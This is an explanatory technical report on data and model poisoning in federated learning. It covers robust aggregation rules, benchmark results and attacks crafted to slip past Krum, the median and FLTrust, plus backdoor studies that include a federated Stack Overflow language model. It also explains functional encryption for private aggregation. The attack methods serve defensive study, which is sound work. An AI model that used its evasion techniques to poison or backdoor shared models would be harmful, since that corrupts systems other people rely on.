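At the realistic shares of malicious clients, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss of accuracy to about 1 percentage point or less on all three datasets. When 0.1% of the clients attacked for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm bounding and not at all with the other two. Norm bounding also takes far less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates. A production server may receive 5,000 updates in a round, which makes about 12.5 million pairs. Capping the number of examples each client can use was highly effective against data poisoning. The training app can enforce this cap because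 data-poisoning attackers do not alter the app.

If clients encrypt their contributions, however, even this simple defence requires each client to prove that its hidden update is small enough.

For systems that link institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning, in which some customers or patients supply false data. It had no effect on a group of 50 institutions, even with plain averaging. They dismissed model poisoning as impractical because an attacker would have to hack a professionally maintained system, or break a contract and perhaps face prosecution. They may well be right, but this is an argument about motives, and they did not test what would happen if someone poisoned the model anyway.

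### Ten hospitals and a million phones

Suppose that two of ten hospitals (20% of the clients) are malicious and that both take part in every round. If all hospitals count equally, the two control 20% of the average. But FedAvg weights hospitals by the number of records they hold, so if the two hold 60% of the patient records, they control 60% of the average.

Controlling 20% of a million phones means controlling 200,000, which would cost an attacker $5 million at $25 each. If the server picks 1,000 phones per round, about 200 of them will be malicious. The numbers are much smaller at the shares of malicious phones that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

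| Malicious share | Out of 10 hospitals | Out of 1 million phones | Average number among 1,000 phones picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 200,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 1 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | Less than one | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.01% | Less than one | 100 | 0.1 |

If 0.01% of phones are malicious, a malicious phone takes part in roughly one round in ten. If the server limits every update to the size of a typical honest one, that phone has about a thousandth of the influence in that round. Without a limit, it can replace the whole model. A hundred phones would cost only $2,500, so the price of the hardware alone cannot justify the 0.01% figure. The figure also depends on how hard it is to unlock the phones, avoid detection and keep the attack running.

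These percentages are of little use for a group of ten hospitals, where one malicious member is already 10% of the clients. Its operators need to ask whether any member might attack or be hacked, and how much harm one member could do.

### Objections and flawed tests

Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the provider can keep out fake accounts. If it can't, the attacker doesn't have to hack or buy phones. PoisonedFL, an attack that uses fake clients, reduced the model to nearly random guessing or worse in 29 of the 45 cases that Xie and colleagues tested. This shows that fake clients are dangerous once they get in, but not how easily they could get into a production system.

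Later work also tries to address the objection about realism. *BadSampler* (2024) introduces an attack designed and tested within the production settings that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. In *XFED* (2026), the malicious clients do not communicate with one another, so the attacker does not need to coordinate them but still has to obtain them. In a simulation with 50,000 clients, one version of the attack did more damage than rival attacks against almost every defence except FLTrust.

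The low estimates of harm also leave out backdoors. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 0.01% of the users were enough to plant a backdoor that worked half the time. That system took a plain average of the users' updates, so the result does not show that the attack would succeed against norm bounding.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2025) extended a 2023 paper on flawed evaluations and reviewed 50 papers that propose defences. Many of these ran tests that make a defence look better than it is: about 30% used only MNIST, about half gave all clients similar data, and about 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping.

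With 20% malicious clients and the trimmed mean, the attack of Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. Attacks also did more harm when the clients' data differed more. On small images of clothing, increasing these differences lowered accuracy only from 88% to 86% without an attack. Under attack, accuracy fell from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack lowered it to 51%. When honest clients have different data, their updates lie further apart, so a malicious update is harder to tell apart from them.

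But Khan and colleagues also found that common tests can exaggerate the danger to large systems. Only 24% of the papers tested a cross-device system. In their own test, about 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow trained a language model. An attack by 20% of them, or 60,000 users, did serious damage, but the same attack had no effect when fewer than 2% were malicious, even when the server simply averaged the users' updates.

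Only 4% of the papers reported results for individual clients. Reporting only an average can hide harm, because the average may look reasonable even when the model works badly for some clients. A 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, still recommends that researchers report results per client and vary how much clients' data differ, the share of malicious clients and how often they take part.

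### Large comparisons of attacks and defences

Papers are hard to compare because each uses its own set-up. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used two training methods and gave the clients either similar data or different mixtures of classes, which made 2,040 settings. Every client took part in every round, as in a cross-silo system.

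The table gives the model's accuracy, averaged over the model-poisoning attacks, when clients sent an update after each training step. FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise.

| Aggregation rule | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71% | 47% | 57% | 51% |
| Krum | 70% | 46% | 66% | 44% |
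| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% | 63% | 56% |
| Median | 92% | 52% | 71% | 61% |
| FLAME | 94% | 55% | 75% | 52% |
| FLTrust | 95% | 88% | 75% | 69% |

Without an attack, average accuracy across the rules fell from 97% to 94% on MNIST, and from 75% to 63% on CIFAR-10, when clients held different data. The drop on MNIST was modest, but the differences in data also made most of the defences much weaker. Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than a plain average in that setting.

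FLTrust was the clear exception, but the server in these tests had clean data of the same kind as the clients'. The comparison also left out PoisonedFL, which had defeated FLTrust on handwritten digits. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 46% of the time on average against FLTrust, compared with 9% against Multi-Krum. No single rule was best against both kinds of attack.

Even simple random noise reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 50%, about as much as the attack of Fang and colleagues. This noise was much more disruptive than the realistic random models described earlier because Zhang and colleagues centred it on zero and let the attacker choose its spread. The small shifts of Baruch and colleagues lowered accuracy only to 70% because the formula for their size gave too small a value.

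Attacks also did more harm when more clients were malicious. In a test on MNIST with 50 clients, raising the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 lowered accuracy by another 35% when those clients reversed the direction of their updates. With FLTrust, average accuracy across the strongest model-poisoning attacks fell by only about 1%.

*ProDiGy* (2025) comes closer to the hospital example, with ten clients, three of them malicious, training a model on CIFAR-10. When the clients had similar data, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all kept accuracy at about 80% under the worst attack. When the data differed, existing defences often left the model no more accurate than random guessing (10%). Hospitals' data is likely to differ because they treat different patients. Few studies test attacks on data that differs naturally between hospitals, according to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*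 (2026).

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of realistic conditions. It covers six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables, with 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious. In each round, the server picked ten clients at random and took a plain average of their updates. The clients had different data, computing power and connections.

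Random selection makes it hard for malicious clients to coordinate. If ten of 100 clients are selected each round, an attacker must control about 71 of the 100 to have at least four among the ten in 99% of rounds. Several of the attacks succeeded almost every time under idealised conditions, but their success varied greatly between datasets and rounds under realistic ones. On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, an attack based on unusual inputs remained effective while three others became much weaker. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. On a set of purchase records, one attack succeeded when a particular share of clients was malicious, but it also ruined the model's normal accuracy, which the operator would probably notice.

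Chen and colleagues did not let attackers scale up their updates, partly because more than half of the industrial platforms they examined lack secure aggregation, so the server could see an oversized update. That reasoning does not apply when clients encrypt their updates, so the results may understate the danger in the systems that verifiable functional encryption is meant to protect.

### Attacks on deployed systems

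There appears to be no public report of malicious clients poisoning a named federated learning system in use. Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, in *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, promise examples from healthcare, finance and other fields. But their cases draw on "documented incidents, academic research" or industry material, so a case study might not describe a real attack.

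Good defences probably don't explain the absence of known incidents, since only three of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues examined listed a robust aggregation rule. If crude attacks were both easy and profitable, some would probably have caused visible failures by now, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that crude attacks are rare.

The absence of reported attacks is much weaker evidence against subtle attacks than against obvious ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could have been 85% accurate but reaches only 78–82% because of poisoning. The provider has no clean version to compare it with and may conclude that this is the best the model can do. A backdoor can remain unnoticed for even longer. Encryption would also leave an operator who suspected an attack with little evidence to examine, and a company that found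 an attack might not announce it.

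## Can the server screen out bad contributions when it can read them?

If clients don't encrypt their updates, the server can read every update but still can't see the data they were computed from, so it has to judge which updates to trust from the numbers alone. It can use robust aggregation rules to do this without knowing which clients are malicious.

To resist malicious clients, an aggregation rule has to do more than add up updates multiplied by weights chosen in advance. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can make any such sum equal any value it chooses, unless its own weight is zero. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for a machine that may send anything at all.)

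### Five rules

In the formulas below, $n$ clients each send an update $g_i$, and $g$ is the combined update that the server adds to the global model.

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. For parameter $k$, the median rule takes the middle of the clients' values:

$$g[k] = \mathrm{median}\{g_1[k], \dots, g_n[k]\}$$

The trimmed mean drops the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values and averages those of the remaining clients, $U_k$:

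$$g[k] = \frac{1}{n-2c}\sum_{i \in U_k} g_i[k]$$

The number $c$ should be at least the number of malicious clients, which the server has to guess.

Krum compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most $f$ clients are malicious. For each client, it finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to that client's update, a set written $N_i$, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

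The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Blanchard and colleagues count only the nearest neighbours because two colluding clients can defeat a simpler rule that picks the update closest to all the others. One client sends a very distant update, which shifts the centre of all the updates towards it, and the other sends an update at that centre, which the rule then selects.

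Norm clipping is the norm bounding described earlier. The server shortens any update that exceeds a size limit and then averages them all.

FLTrust, from Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gives the server some evidence of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, which had 100 examples in most of the tests. In each round it trains on this data just as a client would, which produces its own update $g_0$. It then gives each client a trust score:

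$$TS_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\,\lVert g_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An update with a negative cosine gets a score of zero. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, using the trust scores as aggregation weights:

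$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i \cdot \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

Cao and colleagues tested the rule with and without each of these steps, using handwritten digits and clients with different data. The full rule kept the error rate at 6% or below under every attack they tried. Without the cut-off at zero, the error rate reached at least 90% under every attack. Without the rescaling, it reached 94% when malicious clients scaled up their updates. A model trained on the root dataset alone had an error rate of 21%, so including the clients' contributions still improved accuracy.

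### One attacker among five clients

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Four honest clients send the updates A (3, 2), B (4, 1), C (5, 1) and D (0, 4). Client D's data differ from the others', so its update points in a different direction. The honest average is (3, 2). The attacker sends (−27, −18), nine times the honest average in the opposite direction.

With $f = 1$, Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. Client B's update is at a squared distance of 1 from C's and 2 from A's, so it scores 3. A scores 7, C scores 6, D scores 38 and the attacker scores 2,513. Krum adopts B's update because it has the lowest score. Norm clipping uses a limit of 5. If the server's own update is (4, 3), FLTrust assigns trust scores of 1.00 to A, 0.92 to B, 0.90 to C, 0.60 to D and 0 to the attacker.

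| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Average of the honest clients only | (3, 2) |
| Plain average | (−3, −2) |
| Median | (3, 1) |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | (2.33, 1.33) |
| Krum | (4, 1) |
| Norm clipping | (1.55, 1.04) |
| FLTrust | (3.81, 2.27) |

A plain average moves the model in exactly the wrong direction. All the other rules move it in roughly the right direction, though norm clipping halves its progress. Krum excludes client D's update, and the median gives it little weight.

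### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum, and what the other clients will send, can do much better by sending (4.5, 0.2). This update is close to both B and C and scores 1.78, while B and C now score 1.89 each, so Krum selects it. The second parameter then hardly changes when it should have risen by 2. The attacker has more freedom with a real model, because Krum measures only total distance, and an update can be far off in a few parameters while staying close in millions of others.

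The median can fail even when it picks an honest client's value. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction to the honest average. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, attackers can make Krum adopt a reversed copy of the honest average.

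Such attacks work when honest updates vary widely relative to the size of their average. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum assumes that they don't. With ten clients, two of them malicious, their formula requires the true gradient to be more than six times as long as the typical error in an honest client's gradient. This condition is hard to satisfy late in training, when the true gradient becomes small.

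The median and the trimmed mean have stronger guarantees if all clients draw their data from the same source. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, considered $m$ clients with $N$ examples each, a fraction $\alpha$ of them malicious. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, the trimmed mean's error is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nm}}$$

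and no method can do better on the simplest kind of loss function, which has a single lowest point and curves upwards everywhere. With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and 10% malicious clients, the two terms are equal, so the attackers roughly double the error that limited data would cause anyway. But this formula leaves out the number of parameters. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of both rules can grow with the square root of that number if the honest gradients meet only weaker conditions. For a million parameters, that is a factor of a thousand.

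An attacker can get around norm clipping by staying under the limit and pushing the model in the same direction every round, as PoisonedFL does. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust, in which the attacker knew the server's own update. On each of six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate under this attack was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of undefended training without an attack. They acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist, and PoisonedFL later proved to be one.

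### Honest clients who look like attackers

Most of these rules treat unusual updates as suspicious, but a client's update may be unusual because its data are. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) show in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that this can make a rule fail even if every client is honest. Suppose five clients send +1 and six send −1. The average is about −0.09, but the median and Krum both give −1, ignoring the five clients that sent +1.

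They tested this with 20 honest clients and a set of handwritten digits in which some digits were much rarer than others. When all clients had similar data, Krum and the median both reached about 98% accuracy. When the clients held different digits, accuracy fell to 90% with Krum and 80% with the median, because the model learned the common digits but did poorly on the rare ones. Accuracy with a plain average stayed at 99%. In a group of hospitals, the model could likewise do poorly on the kinds of patients that only one hospital treats.

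An attacker can exploit this without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, all the malicious clients copy one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence. When five of 25 clients were malicious and data differed between clients, accuracy was 93% with a plain average, 64% with the median and 37% with Krum. The server can't reject the copies by inspecting them, because each is identical to a genuine update.

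Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called bucketing. The server sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies Krum or the median to the averages. Groups of two halve the variation between honest inputs, but one malicious client can contaminate a whole group, so the malicious share of the inputs may double. In Zhang and colleagues' large comparison, bucketing with Krum had the lowest average accuracy of all the defences under model poisoning, at 39% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10.

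In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) propose a newer remedy, FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates instead. The server lists the highest and the lowest value that any client sent for each parameter. It picks the client whose update lies furthest from both lists, adds several copies of that update to the pool, and takes the median or trimmed mean. The researchers report that this clearly outperformed existing rules in tests with six datasets and 12 attacks. However, the method relies heavily on the client it picks. In the five-client example with the original attack, it would pick D, and adding two copies of D's update would move the median from (3, 1) to (0, 2). Five clients are too few to judge the method by, but the example shows how it can favour one unusual client.

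### A limit on every rule

Some of these failures are unavoidable. Suppose ten hospitals are training a model and the server knows that up to two may be malicious. Two hospitals send updates that pull a parameter towards 10, two pull it equally hard towards 0, and the other six hospitals' data contain almost no information about it. Either pair could be malicious. If the server picks 10 or 0, it may be off by 10, and if it picks 5, it is off by 5 whichever pair is honest.

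Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this kind of argument into a general limit. They describe how much the honest clients' gradients differ with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_H \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_H \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s data, and $L_H$ is the average of these losses. $G$ covers the disagreement that remains even when the average gradient is zero, and $B$ covers how fast the disagreement grows with that gradient. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, no rule can guarantee a useful model unless

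$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

With $B = 0$, this is the familiar requirement that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. If $B^2$ is 2, the limit falls to a quarter. Even below the limit, some error is unavoidable, and it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\; G^2$$

If two of ten hospitals are malicious, the fraction is 1/3 when $B = 0$ and 1 when $B^2 = 2$, so the unavoidable error is three times as large in the second case.

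The proof uses simple loss functions, but Allouah and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even with nearest neighbour mixing, an extra step that first averages each update with those closest to it.

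Without that step, the known guarantees are much weaker. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared error of a slightly modified Krum is at most $6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ times the variance of the honest updates. For two malicious clients out of ten, this factor is 8, while the best any rule could achieve is 1/3.

The limit assumes that the server has only the information that the clients send. With a root dataset, the server can settle the dispute between the hospitals if the dataset contains the right kind of patients. This is why FLTrust can work even when most clients are malicious. When Cao and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, its error rate stayed close to normal with up to 90% malicious clients.

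### The need for clean, representative data

FLTrust's guarantee holds only if the root dataset and the clients' data come from the same source. Cao and colleagues tested how much this matters by increasing the share of the root dataset that came from a single class. The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so a 10% share means the root dataset was representative.

| Share of one class in the root dataset | No attack | Attack designed for FLTrust |
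|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate bias in the root dataset did little harm, but a strong one made the model useless even without an attacker. The five-client example shows why. If the root dataset resembled client D's data and the server computed an update of (−3, 4) from it, A, B and C would all get trust scores of zero. The combined update would be about (−0.3, 4.5) and would come almost entirely from D.

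A suitable dataset is easier to collect for some tasks than for others. For digit recognition, the server's operator can pay people to label a hundred images, and Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such data. They also warn that an insider could poison the root dataset. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues consider it often impractical to assume that the server has such a dataset, because it can't easily know what the clients' data look like, and holding similar data may raise privacy concerns. Both objections are serious for hospitals, which often use federated learning because they can't pool patient records.

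### Which rules hold up

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is still one of the broadest tests of these rules. The table averages their results over two training methods and clients with similar and different data. The first two columns show accuracy under model poisoning, and the last shows how often targeted attacks, including backdoors, succeeded.

| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted attack success, MNIST |
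|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62% | 57% | 77% |
| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% | 62% | 69% |
| Median | 73% | 69% | 42% |
| Norm clipping | 78% | 65% | 76% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% |

FLTrust did best in all three columns, though the earlier caveats about its root data and about targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 still apply. Norm clipping protected accuracy better than Krum or the trimmed mean but did almost nothing against targeted attacks. Among rules that need no root dataset, DnC came closest to FLTrust under model poisoning, with 83% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the clients whose updates lie furthest along it.

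Backdoors remain harder to stop. *BackFed* (2025), a backdoor benchmark, found that the median and the trimmed mean could not effectively stop attackers who take part in many rounds. No robust aggregation rule it tested reliably stopped attackers who keep optimising the trigger.

A server that can read every update can therefore block crude attacks and limit the damage from many subtler ones, especially if it has good root data. But no rule is reliable against all known attacks, and encryption will not make the rules better at telling good updates from bad ones.

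### What each rule has to compute

Each rule requires different calculations, which affects how hard it is to use on encrypted updates.

| Rule | Main calculations | Compares clients with one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | Sort the clients' values for every parameter | Yes |
| Krum | Find the distance between every pair of updates, then sort the distances | Yes |
| Norm clipping | Find the length of each update and compare it with a limit | No |
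| FLTrust | Find the length of each update and its cosine similarity to the server's update | No |

For ten hospitals and a model with a million parameters, the median requires a million separate sorts, and Krum requires 45 distances, each a sum of a million squares. These calculations are easy when the server can read the numbers, but encryption schemes that can add encrypted numbers efficiently usually can't compare them efficiently. A client also can't prove on its own that it has the median value or the lowest Krum score, because both depend on what the other clients sent.

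Norm clipping and FLTrust are better suited to proofs because they check each client separately. A client knows its own update, so it can prove that the sum of the squares of its values is below a limit. If the server publishes its own update, the client can also calculate the numerator of the cosine formula, which is a sum of the client's values, each multiplied by a publicly known number. The lengths in the denominator are harder to handle in a proof because they involve square roots and division.

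Cai and colleagues concluded that existing rules were either too weak against attackers who adapt to them or too complex for fast zero-knowledge proofs. VFEFL therefore keeps the root dataset but uses a modified scoring rule that is easier to prove.

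## How does functional encryption give the server a weighted sum and nothing else?

Whichever scoring rule it uses, the server assigns each client an aggregation weight and then needs the weighted sum of the clients' contributions. Functional encryption can reveal that sum while keeping each contribution hidden, as long as nobody can obtain the wrong decryption keys.

### A key for one calculation

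With ordinary encryption, a person who has the decryption key can read the whole message, and a person without it learns little more than the message's length. Functional encryption allows many different keys for the same message, and each reveals the result of one calculation. Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2011), in *Functional Encryption*, gave the first formal definition. A scheme consists of four algorithms:

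1. Setup creates a public key and a secret master key.
2. Key generation takes the master key and a function $f$, and produces a decryption key for $f$.
3. Encryption turns a message $x$ into a ciphertext.
4. Decryption takes the ciphertext and the key for $f$, and outputs $f(x)$.

Ordinary encryption is the special case in which the only available function is $f(x) = x$. In the informal description of the security goal by Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2012), an attacker with keys for several functions may learn the results of those functions, but nothing else about $x$.

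Homomorphic encryption also allows calculations on encrypted data, but the result stays encrypted. In a talk on functional encryption, Boneh illustrated the difference with a spam filter. With homomorphic encryption, a mail server can attach an encrypted verdict to each message but can't read the verdict, so it can't use it to block spam. With functional encryption, the server learns whether each message is spam and nothing else about it.

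In federated learning, homomorphic encryption would give the server an encrypted average that someone else has to decrypt. In the simplest systems, the key that decrypts the average would also decrypt each client's contribution. Functional encryption instead allows a key that reveals only the average.

### A weighted sum with small numbers

Functional encryption for arbitrary functions is far too demanding for this purpose, but federated averaging needs only a weighted sum. If $x_i$ is client $i$'s number and $y_i$ its aggregation weight, the sum is

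$$\langle x, y \rangle = \sum_i x_i\, y_i$$

Mathematicians call this an inner product. Efficient schemes for inner products have existed since 2015 and rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

In a toy version, two clients have the secrets 3 and 5, and everybody knows the number $h = 7$. To encrypt a number $x$, a client with secret $s$ sends $s \cdot h + x$.

| Client | Secret | Data | Ciphertext | Aggregation weight |
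|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 × 7 + 2 = 23 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 × 7 + 4 = 39 | 2 |

The decryption key for the weights (1, 2) is the weighted sum of the secrets, 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13. The server adds the ciphertexts with the same weights and gets 1 × 23 + 2 × 39 = 101. It then subtracts 13 × 7 = 91 to get 10, which is the correct weighted sum, 1 × 2 + 2 × 4.

The server doesn't need the individual secrets, because their weighted sum is enough to remove them all at once. The result doesn't reveal the clients' individual data either. A result of 10 could come from the clients sending 2 and 4, 4 and 3, or 8 and 1.

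The toy ciphertexts do reveal the data, because anyone can divide 23 and 39 by 7 and see the remainders, 2 and 4.

### Why the numbers go into exponents

To prevent this, the real scheme does the same arithmetic in the exponents of a group in which discrete logarithms are hard. Chotard, Dufour Sans and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralized Multi-Client Functional Encryption for Inner Product*, first present a simple version in which client $i$ sends

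$$c_i = g^{x_i} \cdot H(\ell)^{s_i}$$

Here $\ell$ is a label, such as the number of the round, and $H$ is a hash function that turns it into a group element. This element replaces the 7 in the toy version. The key is still the weighted sum of the secrets, $k = \sum_i y_i s_i$, and the server computes

$$\frac{\prod_i c_i^{\,y_i}}{H(\ell)^{k}} = g^{\langle x, y \rangle}$$

The same calculation works in the earlier toy group, the powers of 2 with remainders after division by 23. Let $H(\ell)$ be 13, which is $2^7$. Client 1 computes $2^2 \times 13^3$ and sends 2, and client 2 computes $2^4 \times 13^5$ and sends 18. The server computes $2 \times 18^2$, which is 4, and divides it by $13^{13}$, which is 8. The result is 12, because 12 × 8 = 96 leaves a remainder of 4. Since 12 is $2^{10}$, the weighted sum is 10.

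The scheme's security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption, which here means roughly that someone who doesn't know $s$ can't tell $H(\ell)^s$ from a random group element, even after seeing the same secret used with other labels. A client can therefore keep one secret throughout training.

The disadvantage is that the server obtains $g^{10}$ and must solve a discrete logarithm to recover 10. This is practical only if the answer is fairly small. Clients therefore convert their parameters to whole numbers, for instance 0.123 to 123, and the server converts the sum back.

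The server can find the sum without trying every possible answer. If the sum is below a million, it can store $g^0$ to $g^{999}$ in a table and repeatedly divide its result by $g^{1000}$ until it finds a match. For a sum of 345,678, it finds $g^{678}$ in the table after 345 divisions. This method, called baby-step giant-step, needs about ten times as much work for a range a hundred times larger. The server has to repeat the search for every parameter, but it can reuse the table.

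### Labels keep rounds apart

Multi-input functional encryption schemes have no labels, so the server can combine any ciphertext from client 1 with any from client 2, including ones from different rounds. Several works discuss this "mix-and-match" problem, including *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (2025).

Suppose client 1's number rises from 2 to 5 in the second round and the toy scheme still uses $h = 7$. Client 1 sends 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. The server combines this with client 2's old ciphertext and gets 26 + 2 × 39 − 91 = 13. This is 3 more than before, so the server learns exactly how much client 1's number changed.

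Multi-client functional encryption prevents this by adding labels. If the label for the second round changes $h$ to 9, client 1 sends 3 × 9 + 5 = 32. Combining this with client 2's old ciphertext gives 110. Subtracting 13 × 7 leaves 19, and subtracting 13 × 9 leaves −7, neither of which is the true mixed sum of 13. In the real scheme, the server would get a random-looking group element, and its search for a small exponent would fail.

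A client must also never encrypt two numbers under the same label. If client 1 hid both 2 and 6 behind the same 21, it would send 23 and 27, and everyone could see that its two numbers differ by 4. The security proof by Chotard and colleagues covers only one ciphertext per client and label. A model has many parameters, so either the label has to identify the parameter as well as the round, or each parameter needs its own secret.

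### What a key for (1, 0, 0) reveals

Suppose three clients take part and the server obtains a key for the aggregation weights (1, 0, 0). These weights remove clients 2 and 3 from the sum, so the server can read client 1's entire contribution. The leak comes from issuing a key for these weights, since the encryption itself worked as designed.

Less obvious combinations are just as harmful. Keys for (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) look harmless separately, but subtracting the first result from the second reveals client 3's number. In general, Chotard and colleagues point out, a server with as many independent keys as there are numbers in the sum can recover every number. Sometimes a single key is enough. If every client's number is a whole number below 1,000, a key for (1, 1,000, 1,000,000) might return 5,004,002, which tells the server that the clients' numbers are 2, 4 and 5.

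Even an honest server can collect too many keys if the aggregation weights change from round to round, as they do in FLTrust. In the simple scheme the ciphertexts have labels but the keys don't, so a new key also works on old ciphertexts. Suppose the weights in the two-client example change from (1, 2) to (1, 3) in the second round. The new key is 3 + 15 = 18. Applied to the ciphertexts from the first round, it gives 23 + 3 × 39 − 18 × 7 = 14. The old key gave 10, and only client 2's weight changed, by 1, so client 2's number was 14 − 10 = 4.

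A system whose weights change therefore needs either single-round keys or fresh secrets. Whoever issues the keys also has to check the weights and keep track of what earlier keys revealed.

### Leaving the keys to an authority

*HybridAlpha* (Xu, Baracaldo and colleagues, 2019), an early federated system, gives this job to a trusted outside party. This authority creates all the keys, and the server has to ask it for a decryption key in each round. Xu and colleagues suggest that a central bank could play this role for banks, or a consulting firm for other industries.

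The authority filters out dangerous requests such as (1, 0, 0). A request must include at least $t$ clients, where $t$ is more than half of the total, and must give them all the same weight. Requiring equal weights also prevents the server from giving more weight to clients with more data, unless the clients scale their own contributions before encrypting them.

However, the published filter checks each request separately. With ten clients and $t = 6$, the server could request one key for the average of all ten contributions and another for the average of nine of them. Both requests would pass, and the server could then recover the remaining client's contribution by subtracting nine times the second average from ten times the first.

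HybridAlpha's clients also add random noise for differential privacy, but this would give limited protection here. Each client adds only a fraction of the required noise, because the server is supposed to see its contribution only as part of a larger sum.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Functional Encryption, Revisited* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) concluded that existing federated systems based on functional encryption had security problems because they misused multi-input schemes. The paper's alternative sets up a fresh instance of the encryption for each subset of clients, so a key for nine clients should be useless on ciphertexts made for all ten. The security proof still assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

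A trusted authority is also a risk, since it could decrypt every contribution if it were dishonest or hacked. Hospitals that had such a trusted party might simply ask it to combine the models.

### Letting the clients make the key

Decentralised multi-client functional encryption, which Chotard and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes the authority. Each client chooses its own secret and contributes a key share for the weights it has approved. In the toy example, client 1's share is 1 × 3 = 3 and client 2's is 2 × 5 = 10, and these add up to the key, 13.

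The clients can't send these shares openly, because the server knows the weights and could divide 10 by 2 to get client 2's secret, so they encrypt the shares with a second layer of the same scheme. Suppose their secrets for this layer are 2 and 6 and the public number is 9. Client 1 sends 2 × 9 + 3 = 21 and client 2 sends 6 × 9 + 10 = 64, which add up to 85. The server received the sum of the second-layer secrets, 8, during setup. It subtracts 8 × 9 = 72 from 85 and gets 13, the sum of the two shares.

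The second layer always computes a plain sum, so it needs only one key, however often the aggregation weights change. The clients need to interact only once, during setup. After that, each can send its ciphertexts and key shares without waiting for the others.

In the real scheme, the server obtains $g^k$, where $k$ is the decryption key, but it can't find $k$ by searching because $k$ is a huge random number. Chotard and colleagues solve this problem with a pairing, an operation that combines two group elements into a third whose exponent is the product of theirs. The pairing lets the server use $g^k$ to remove the masks without knowing $k$.

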